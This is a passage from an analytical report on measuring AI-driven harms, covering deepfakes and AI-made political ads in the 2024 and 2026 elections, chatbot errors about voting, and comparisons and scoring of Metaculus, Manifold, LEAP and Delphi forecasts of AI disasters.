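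Others think researchers looked for the wrong thing. An interviewee in NPR (2024) described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem", in which people simply gave up. Content can also influence people without deceiving them. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency. Few viewers can have believed the video was real, so a count of deceived voters would be close to zero even if the video won votes.

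There is a good statistical reason to take this second view seriously. Suppose a fake reaches 5% of voters and persuades 2% of those to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.1% of all voters, and it changes the gap between the candidates by 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close election. If pollsters wanted to detect a change of 0.1 points in one candidate's support by comparing a poll from before with a poll from after, each poll would need about

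0.5 × (1.96 ÷ 0.001)² ≈ 1.9 million people.

Here 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the combined variance of two answers when support is near 50%. Ordinary polls have about a thousand respondents.

Comparing people who saw the fake with people who did not would take only about 4,800 people in each group, because the groups would differ by 2 points. But people who already dislike a candidate are more likely to follow accounts that attack that candidate, and so to see the fake. The groups would therefore differ even if the fake persuaded nobody.

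Slow effects are even harder to measure. If trust in genuine recordings falls over ten years, AI will be only one of many things that changed in that time. The record of 2024 is therefore good evidence against the prediction that fakes would visibly upset many elections, but very weak evidence about shifts of a tenth of a point or a gradual loss of trust. People who fear these small or slow harms should still say what they would expect to observe if they were wrong, which few of them have done.

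### The American midterms of 2026

By 2026 political campaigns had lost much of their caution. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads made at least partly with AI. It published the first figures in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and an update in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October count. The final figure below comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

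| Date | Ads found | Spending | Ads that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

Deck notes that the final sum is more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. The ratio is so large mainly because the Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaign. The sums are still a small share of all advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* puts advertising spending on House, Senate and governors' races at just under $3 billion by 9 August, and the early September figure of $80 million is less than 3% of that.

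The total was fairly easy to forecast once the campaign was under way, though a forecaster in 2024 would have had little chance of getting it right. Between 4 September and 11 October, spending rose by about $1.5 million a day. At that pace it would have reached $172 million by election day, 3 November. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached $191 million. If Poynter's figure continues the Wesleyan series, a forecaster in October could have come within 10% of it.

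The disclosure figures are less reliable than the totals. The Wesleyan researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for telltale visuals, so they were more likely to find an ad that carried a disclaimer. Of the 220 ads in October, about 59 (27%) had a label and 161 did not. If the researchers found every labelled ad but only half of the unlabelled ones, there would really be 322 unlabelled ads, and the labelled share would be 15%. The fall from 48% in May could also mean that the researchers got better at finding unlabelled ads.

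An unlabelled ad does not necessarily deceive anyone, but every ad adds equally to the count. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake. Others went much further. One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

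#### From ads to voters

Much less is known about reach. In June, PolitiFact found in Meta's public ad library that one group's AI ads had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times. If the average viewer saw them seven times, they reached only 200,000 people. The figure does not cover the group's X profile, which still had most of its AI ads.

A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This is worrying, but both may have little effect. Study participants also watch what researchers show them, while voters can scroll past an ad or see the other side's reply. Some AI ads may even hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence of a backlash.

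In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) takes the election results as a sign that the ads failed. Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Republicans suffered heavy losses even though their side placed about 90% of the AI ads, by Deck's account.

The results alone cannot establish whether the AI ads had an effect, because Republicans might have lost more seats without them, or fewer. Nearly all the ads came from the party that had a bad year, so a simple comparison of AI spending with results would make AI look harmful to its users even if it had no effect. A better test would compare similar districts where the same party did and did not use AI ads, or have a campaign choose at random where to show them.

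The election also did not rule out slower effects. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude, "I'm not going to believe anything". In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts also fear voters will start to doubt things that are real. A count of fakes would not capture this doubt, such as when a voter dismisses a genuine video of a candidate taking a bribe.

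#### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots produce false information without anyone intending to deceive. Millions of Americans turned to them for information about the midterms. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that the chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

McQue also cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That implies about 21% of adults, or more than 50 million people. If one in ten of them had asked a single question about how to vote, and 10% of the answers were wrong (both rates are invented), chatbots would have given over 500,000 wrong answers. There is no good estimate of how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot.

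Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of chatbots' answers about elections inaccurate in 2024. In a test that the company Forum AI published in May 2026, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two tests used different questions and different definitions of an error, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots improved. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. To produce a useful series, testers would need to ask the same products the same kinds of question before every election.

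### Three questions that could be settled

It is possible to write workable forecasting questions about information harm, as long as nobody mistakes them for questions about all of it. These three would each resolve from published sources:

| | AI political ads | Market fall | Annulled election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | American campaigns spend heavily on ads made with AI | A fake made with AI moves share prices | An authority annuls a national vote, partly because of AI |
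| Source | The Wesleyan Media Project's last total published by 31 December 2028 | Published index prices; Reuters, AP and Bloomberg for the cause | The authority's written decision |
| Threshold | $1 billion | The S&P 500 falls 1% within 30 minutes, and two of the three agencies name the fake as the main cause within a week | One election, with the use of AI among the stated reasons |
| Window | 1 January 2027 to 7 November 2028 | 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |

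The question about ads is the easiest to forecast because there is a recent data series for it. Spending would have to rise more than fivefold from 2026, which is a large increase, but 2028 is a presidential election year. The question should be void if the Wesleyan researchers stop publishing a total or change what they count. Ad spending excludes free posts, including most fakes by anonymous accounts, and counts an ad showing a harmless handshake the same way as one showing an invented speech. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the ads.

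The Pentagon picture would have fallen well short of the threshold for a market fall. The threshold is deliberately high because a 0.3% dip that lasts a few minutes does little damage. Ordinary news can easily push the index down by 1% in half an hour, so the answer would depend mainly on what the agencies report about the cause. The question doesn't cover a fake that ruins one company without moving the whole index, which is probably the more likely kind of harm, or panics outside the stock market, such as a run on a small bank.

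Romania's annulled vote would have met the third question's criteria because the judges mentioned AI among their reasons. If the question required AI to have changed the result, it would probably have resolved as no. The looser wording is easier to settle, but the answer then depends on judges' willingness to intervene and on what they write in their rulings. It leaves out every election that a fake influenced without a court intervening, and it could count a case in which the losing side exaggerated AI's role.

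None of these questions covers what people believe, and counts of ads or court rulings can't substitute for measuring it. Researchers could measure it by repeating one experiment every year, showing a new sample of people a mix of real and fake clips and recording how many of each they accept. The share of *real* clips that people reject would be the more valuable figure. A rise from 10% to 20% would be a serious loss even if no fake fooled anybody that year.

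## What do forecasting platforms and expert panels predict, and why do they differ?

When records are too sparse to give a reliable rate, forecasters can pool people's judgement. Two platforms and two expert panels have published probabilities that AI will cause a serious disaster, which seem hard to reconcile. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or do $1 billion in damage before 2032. In mid-2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave only a 62% chance of an AI disaster by 2050, though the two questions used different thresholds.

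### Who predicted what

Metaculus listed its malfunction forecasts beside an older question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The 80% figure apparently came from 141 forecasters. A second question, with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, stood at 40%, apparently from 41 forecasters. Both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

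Traders in the Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. Those estimates date from late October 2025, when 71 people had traded. The losses must come from a single event, and each death counts as $10 million.

The question's creator explained some borderline cases in the comments. A disaster would still count if people had failed to check on the AI system as their contract required, which is the opposite of Metaculus's rule. An ordinary bomb that terrorists built using ChatGPT would not count, but a new and much more powerful type of bomb would. When one commenter wondered whether a chatbot had written the faulty CrowdStrike code, the creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted.

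The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that an "AI-driven" event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. An earlier round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

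The MIT-led survey of 272 experts was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 types of AI risk, but each rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

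| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A loss of $50 billion, near the top of the mid-severity band, falls between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels used by Saeri and colleagues. They first set the bottom of "catastrophic" at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. They did not raise the top of "severe" to match.

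The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They expected only five risks to stay above 10% if governments and companies adopted practical, cost-effective safeguards.

### Converting the forecasts to yearly rates

An 80% chance over six years and a 62% chance over 25 years are hard to compare directly. Rearranging the steady-rate formula, *p* = 1 − e^(−*rt*), turns each forecast into a yearly rate:

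*r* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*.

In mid-October 2025, about 6.2 years remained before 2032, so Metaculus's 80% implies 1.609/6.2, or about 0.26 disasters a year (one every four years). LEAP's experts were forecasting over about 24.6 years, so their 62% implies 0.968/24.6, or about 0.04 a year (one every 25 years).

| Source | Threshold | Forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 0.26 |
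| Manifold | $1 billion, at $10 million per death | 71% by end of 2030 | 0.24 |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 0.08 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 70% by end of 2050 | 0.05 |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by end of 2050 | 0.04 |
| LEAP public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 35% by end of 2050 | 0.02 |
| MIT Delphi, dangerous capabilities | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 21.5% by September 2030 | 0.05 |

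The two platforms nearly agree at the $1 billion threshold, despite their different rules. The large gap is between the platforms and LEAP.

The assumption of a steady rate probably doesn't explain the difference, because LEAP's forecasters didn't expect most of the danger to come very early or very late. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if the event happened at all, there was a 25% chance it would happen before the end of 2031 and a 50% chance before the end of 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. The yearly rate would then be 0.03 until 2031, 0.05 for the next four years and 0.04 after that.

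A steady rate is therefore a fair description of LEAP's forecast, and the two forecasts differ more without that assumption. Over the years both cover, Metaculus's rate is 0.26, almost nine times LEAP's 0.03.

### How much do the thresholds explain?

Metaculus's financial threshold is $1 billion, a hundredth of LEAP's, so it covers many more events. But its death threshold is 100, twice LEAP's. The only malfunctions that should count for Metaculus but not for LEAP are those that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. Anyone who accepts both Metaculus's 80% and LEAP's 16% has to give such a malfunction at least a 64% chance.

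This would require a rate of about 0.165 a year. Of the three best-known billion-dollar digital failures in the nine years to 2025, only the CrowdStrike outage was a malfunction, a rate of 0.11 a year. Costly AI malfunctions would therefore have to happen more often than costly malfunctions of all kinds did in that short list. That is a lot to expect by 2032, though it is possible, because the list is incomplete and AI is writing and running more and more software.

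The difference in wording makes the gap harder to explain, because Metaculus's narrower rule should make its forecast lower than LEAP's. Metaculus excludes misuse, but LEAP's forecasters seem to have counted it, since they mentioned cyberattacks and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Metaculus's second question shows that the sources really do disagree. Every event that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also passes LEAP's thresholds, so if an "AI-driven" event can be a malfunction, LEAP's probability should be at least as high as Metaculus's over the same period. But LEAP's is about 16% and Metaculus's is 40%. The seven months between the forecasts explain little of the gap, since Metaculus's rate would still give 37% for mid-2026 to the end of 2031.

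Metaculus's yearly rate falls from 0.26 at its lower threshold to 0.08 at its higher one, a factor of 3.2. The rate from LEAP's experts is 0.03, smaller by another factor of 2.7, even though LEAP's thresholds are lower than Metaculus's higher one. On a multiplicative scale, then, about half of the gap between 0.26 and 0.03 comes from something other than thresholds or wording.

### Who answers

The most obvious remaining explanation is that different people answered. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who seek out questions about AI disasters may be more worried than most. The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts the same questions to a panel it recruited.

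Whether experts or superforecasters give higher estimates varies by question. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters have. On LEAP's harm question, however, the median superforecaster's estimate was 8 percentage points higher than the median expert's.

Beliefs about AI progress may matter more. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. If the risk of smaller disasters depends on progress to a roughly similar extent, a crowd that expects rapid progress could easily give a rate 2.7 times higher than one that doesn't.

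The experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. A median of 62% can therefore come from experts with very different views, and a panel with slightly different members might have a noticeably different median.

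### Subtracting one Metaculus forecast from the other

Metaculus's questions are nested, because any disaster that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. Subtracting 40% from 80% gives a 40% chance that the worst AI malfunction before 2032 falls between the two thresholds, a range that covers the upper part of the mid-severity band. The chance that at least one malfunction of that size happens could be higher. If AI caused both a $2 billion failure and a $300 billion one, the smaller failure would be in the range but the worst would not.

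The subtraction also shows that Metaculus's forecasters expect the rate of disasters to fall by a factor of only 3.2 as the financial threshold rises 200-fold. With the tail exponent of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for data breaches, the rate would fall by a factor of about 41, and the chance of passing the higher threshold would be about 4%, not 40%.

The two forecasts fit together better if most of the expected disasters are deadly rather than costly, because the death threshold rises only tenfold and an exponent of 0.5 would produce the fall between them. But reconciling Metaculus's lower question with LEAP requires the opposite assumption, that most AI disasters will cost billions and kill few people. It is hard to find one set of assumptions that fits all three forecasts.

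More likely, the 41 people who answered the second question were more pessimistic than the 141 who answered the first. If so, the forecasts differ partly because different groups made them. Asking the same people both questions on one page would be better, because they could see that their answers have to be consistent.

### Eighteen risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe

The MIT study's numbers look even less compatible with LEAP's. LEAP's experts implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of *any* AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The MIT study's Delphi experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a period one year shorter. Their financial threshold was also $100 billion, but their death threshold was 1 million.

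Differences between the questions explain some of the gap. The Delphi experts could also call harm catastrophic if it destroyed democracy or privacy worldwide, even if no one could put a price on it. The harm also did not have to come from a single event. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years. If AI fraud cost the world $20 billion a year, it would reach $100 billion in that time without any single event that LEAP could count. The business-as-usual scenario also excludes new safeguards. With practical safeguards in place, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12%.

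These differences might reconcile LEAP's forecast with any one of the Delphi risks. Reconciling it with all of them is much harder.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks by multiplying, because they did not ask about joint probabilities and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, multiplying would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18), but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

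Adding the risks' probabilities gives the expected number that will turn catastrophic, even if the risks are correlated. The probabilities of the five most severe risks add up to 90%. Another 13 risks have at least a 10% probability each, and the other six at least 5% each. The total is at least 2.5, so on these figures we should expect two or three of the 24 risks to turn catastrophic by September 2030.

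Taken literally, the Delphi numbers imply at least a 21.5% chance of one or more catastrophes, because that is the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The chance could be as low as 21.5% only if a typical catastrophe fell under more than 11 of the 24 categories at once. Some overlap is plausible, but not that much, so the numbers imply a considerably higher chance and an even larger disagreement with LEAP.

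There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. Someone who has no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes may put 20 in each, or at least a few in every box. The results for one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems, suggest that this happened. None of the ten kinds of harm in the scale directly covers harm to an AI system, so the experts had to adapt the column on human rights, which they found difficult. Yet this risk, like every other, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

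The "18 of 24" figure is also fragile. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a reference level for comparison and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes 10%. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing the Metaculus question on 1,000 deaths. That is a weak check, because anything from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%.

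#### Means and medians

The Delphi percentages are means, while LEAP's are medians. Suppose nine experts give a catastrophe a 3% chance and a tenth gives it 75%. Their median is 3% and their mean is 10.2%, so one very worried expert can raise a mean estimate above the 10% threshold. The choice between mean and median matters most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues found theirs did about the probability of catastrophe.

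Medians have a different weakness, which affects the 16% figure for LEAP. Consider three invented experts:

| Expert | Disaster by 2050 | By 2031, if it happens by 2050 | Disaster by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 6% |

Multiplying the two medians, 62% and 25%, gives about 16%, but the median expert's forecast for 2031 is 6%. With other numbers, the product could be too low. Adding medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts give one disaster probabilities of 0%, 10% and 50%, and give a second, mutually exclusive disaster 50%, 10% and 0%. Each disaster has a median of 10%, so the medians add up to 20%. But the three experts' probabilities that either disaster happens are 50%, 20% and 50%, which have a median of 50%.

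The safe method is to multiply or add each person's answers first, then take the median. The 16% is a rough reconstruction, but the true median for 2031 would have to be more than twice that to match Metaculus's 40%.

### What the forecasters expect to go wrong

LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon were less common answers.

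The first two could plausibly cause billions of dollars in losses, but no known case comes near LEAP's financial threshold. Even NotPetya cost only about a tenth of that amount. An infrastructure failure would be more likely to meet the criteria by killing 50 people, for instance by cutting power to hospitals during a heatwave. Such deaths are spread across many places, and investigators may take months to count them and determine their cause.

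Military systems could pass the death threshold in seconds, but it is difficult to attribute the deaths to AI. Readers might disagree about whether the US strike on an Iranian primary school was AI-driven, because a targeting system reportedly played a part but officers approved it. LEAP's forecast may therefore depend on how its organisers interpret "AI-driven" in a war. Metaculus would exclude the strike if the system worked as intended or its operators were negligent.

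Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for a 25-year forecast, since a single airliner crash can exceed it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20 accidents and attacks worldwide each year kill at least 50 people apiece. LEAP's rate of 0.04 a year would mean that AI drives only one in 500 of them. If AI drove one in 100, the chance of at least one AI-driven event of this size by 2050 would be over 99%.

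LEAP's yearly rate hardly changes between the early 2030s and 2050, though one would also expect it to rise as people hand more vehicles, weapons and power grids over to AI. Forecasters may expect safety to improve as fast as use grows. They may also think people will stop describing accidents as AI-driven once AI is part of everything. If neither explanation holds, 62% looks too low for 2050, even if 16% is reasonable for 2031.

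### Small crowds, play money and distant deadlines

Self-selection is a bigger problem than sampling error for these crowds, even though they are all fairly small. The 95% confidence interval for the Delphi study's highest figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which is narrow compared with the ninefold gap between Metaculus and LEAP. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through their own list and through referrals, but only 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who answer surveys about AI risk may be more concerned about it than experts in general, and inviting more people in the same way would not correct for that.

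Markets with very few traders can produce strange numbers. Only three people had traded on *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* when Manifold showed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion by 2027. About 98% of that figure came from the top bracket, which was trading at 5%. Because that bracket has no upper limit, the expected toll depended almost entirely on the value the software assigned to it.

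Thin trading also affects the $1 billion question. In July 2025 the prices on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* were 53% for the end of 2028, 55% for 2029 and 71% for 2030. These prices implied that, if no such incident had happened by the start of the year, the chance of one was 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030. Probably nobody expected such a jump. By late October the price for 2029 had risen to 62%, which removed most of the jump, although only one new trader had joined.

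Traders risk only play money, and they have little reason to correct prices on questions that settle years from now. If a trader is confident that the true chance of a disaster for 2030 is 60%, not the market's 71%, they can pay 29 units for a bet against it that is worth 40 on average. That is a gain of 38%, but over five years it comes to only about 6% a year, and a bet that settles next month could easily earn more. Using real money would not solve this, because it would be tied up for just as long.

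The creator's promise to resolve unclear cases as "N/A" also distorts the price. Traders get their money back in those cases, so the price should reflect only the clear outcomes. If the chance of a clear yes is 40%, a clear no 30% and an unclear case 30%, the price should be 40/70, or about 57%. A reader who took that price as the probability of a disaster that AI clearly caused would overestimate it by 17 percentage points.

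Traders have more reason to correct a price when a question's deadline is nearer. Manifold's $100 million loss-of-control question for 2026 stood at 25% in May of that year, with 26 traders. Scaling the $1 billion question's rate of 0.24 a year to $100 million, using a tail exponent of 0.7, would give about 53% for the remaining seven and a half months. The newer question excludes human misuse, which may explain part of the difference, but Manifold's traders may also be less pessimistic when they expect an answer soon.

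Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up money, but they may wait until 2032 for a score, and LEAP forecasters may wait until 2050. In the meantime, a year without a disaster is only weak evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose one forecaster believes that a certain kind of AI disaster happens at a rate of 0.26 a year, and another believes the rate is 0.03. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by e^0.23, or about 1.26. It would take ten such years to shift the odds tenfold, whereas a single disaster would shift them almost ninefold towards the higher rate.

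## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Nobody can score forecasts for 2050 yet, but ten Metaculus questions about AI harm before 2025 provide a first test of such forecasts. Nine of them resolved as no.

### Ten questions and one yes

Several of the questions concern attacks on computer systems. The infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred required a disaster that cost more than $1 billion and was widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. They also asked about a theft of intellectual property worth more than $10 million. Metaculus had a similar question about voting systems, and its *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was about an AI system breaking into another computer by itself.

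The question about a major cyberattack using language models had a lower bar than its title suggests. According to the criteria on Manifold, which ran a copy of the question, one death, $10 million in damage or a hospital unable to carry out its basic functions was enough.

Other questions depended on what somebody would say or print. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election due to a* (2023) would resolve yes only if a losing politician blamed a deepfake. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to influence* (2023) would resolve yes only if Meta reported a covert campaign that used AI to influence the 2024 presidential election. The only question that resolved yes was Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage make the* (2022), which required a front-page story. The oldest question, also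 from Metaculus, was whether a deepfake of a candidate in the 2018 US midterms would get two million views.

| Event | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Steady forecast with the same lifetime score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reports a covert AI campaign in the 2024 election | 66% | No | 0.4356 | 72% |
| Cyberattack using language models before 30 September 2024 | 35% | No | 0.1225 | Not given |
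| Damaging deepfake on a front page in 2023 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 | 62% |
| Candidate deepfake with two million views in 2018 | 20% | No | 0.0400 | 23% |
| AI breaks into a computer by itself before 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 5% |
| Theft of intellectual property over $10 million before 2025 | 5% (October 2024) | No | 0.0025 | Not given |
| Politician blames a lost election on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 65% |
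| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion before 2025 | 0.5% | No | Under 0.0001 | 3% |
| Cyberattack using language models before 2025 | 0.4% | No | Under 0.0001 | 44% |
| Major attack on voting systems before 2025 | 0.1% | No | Under 0.0001 | 7% |

The outcome of the theft question comes from a copy on Manifold.

The crowd's average Brier score is 0.067. A forecaster who answered 0% every time would have scored 0.100, entirely because of the front-page question. Without that question, that forecaster would have scored a perfect 0, and the crowd's average would still be 0.067. Adding RAND's question about state cyberattacks, which stood at 4% and resolved as no, lowers both averages slightly.

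The Meta question accounts for almost two thirds of the crowd's total penalty. If Meta had reported such a campaign, the crowd's average penalty would have been 0.035, and the average for always forecasting "no" would have been 0.200. So one company's decision about what to publish could have changed the crowd's record from mediocre to excellent.

#### Last forecasts are the easy ones

By late December 2024, anyone could see that no AI cyberattack had caused a $1 billion disaster that year, so forecasting a 0.5% chance of one took little skill. The forecast also came too late to help anyone prepare.

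Metaculus also publishes a "baseline score", which covers the whole time a question was open. At each moment the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *q*),

where *q* is the probability that the crowd gave to what eventually happened. Certainty in the right answer scores 100, a 50% forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score below zero. Metaculus then averages the score over time.

Metaculus reports a baseline score of only 16.2 for the cyberattack question with the 2025 deadline. Solving the formula for *q* gives 0.56, so the crowd scored the same as a steady forecast of 44%, although its last forecast was 0.4%. The question about a politician blaming a deepfake ended at 1%, but its baseline score of −51.7 matches a steady forecast of 65%. Metaculus gives the infrastructure question a baseline score of 95.1, which matches a steady forecast of 3%, so forecasters thought the disaster unlikely all along.

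The last column of the table gives these steady forecasts for the eight questions with published baseline scores. Their average Brier score would be about 0.17, compared with 0.125 for a forecast of 0% on every question. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the crowd did worse over the life of the questions than a constant 0% forecast would have.

The crowd's early forecasts may still have been reasonable. In 2023 many people thought AI would transform hacking and election campaigns within months, and a 44% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. The 35% forecast for the earlier cyberattack deadline is harder to defend if it was still the crowd's forecast in September 2024. However, Metaculus had only 32 forecasters on that question, and some may never have updated their answers.

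### How many questions would be enough?

Six of the ten final forecasts were 5% or lower, and none of those six events happened. If the forecasts were exactly right and the questions were independent, the chance that none would happen was 88%. If every event had been five times as likely as the crowd forecast, that chance would still have been 51%. These outcomes are therefore only weak evidence against a fivefold underestimate.

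To see how many questions a proper test needs, suppose that forecasters give 5% to a long list of events that in fact happen 10% of the time. The number of independent questions needed to detect the error is about

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Here *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ the true one. The value of *z*₁ sets how often the test may raise a false alarm, and *z*₂ sets how often it catches a real error. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of catching the error, this gives

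(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 150.

That is enough to test only whether events happen too often. A test for whether they happen too often or too rarely uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and needs about 185 questions. If the stated chance is 1% and the true chance is 2%, the first test needs about 800 questions and the second about 980.

At ten resolved questions a year, reaching 150 would take 15 years. By then, the AI systems and many of the forecasters would be different, so the test would measure the accuracy of an earlier group.

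#### Questions that stand or fall together

The formula also assumes that the ten answers are independent, which is clearly false. A qualifying cyberattack in the summer of 2024 would have made the answer to both cyberattack questions yes. If an AI system as good at hacking as those of 2026 had come out in early 2024, six of the ten answers could have changed together.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 harms a 5% chance of happening next year. There is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would make each harm 41% likely, and without it each is 1% likely. The 5% forecast is exactly right, since 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%. But there is a 90% chance that the breakthrough doesn't happen, in which case the expected number of harms is 0.2 and the forecaster looks like an alarmist. If it does happen, the expected number is about eight, and the forecaster seems to have missed an obvious danger.

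Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of questions in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. If 150 questions come from ten years, with 15 a year and a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 62 independent ones. The forecaster would need 360 such questions to match 150 independent ones. More questions about the same year help less and less, because they mostly measure the same luck.

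### What larger track records show

Few questions about harm have resolved, so we can look at how the same kinds of people did on other subjects. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

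Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, and a typical one would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

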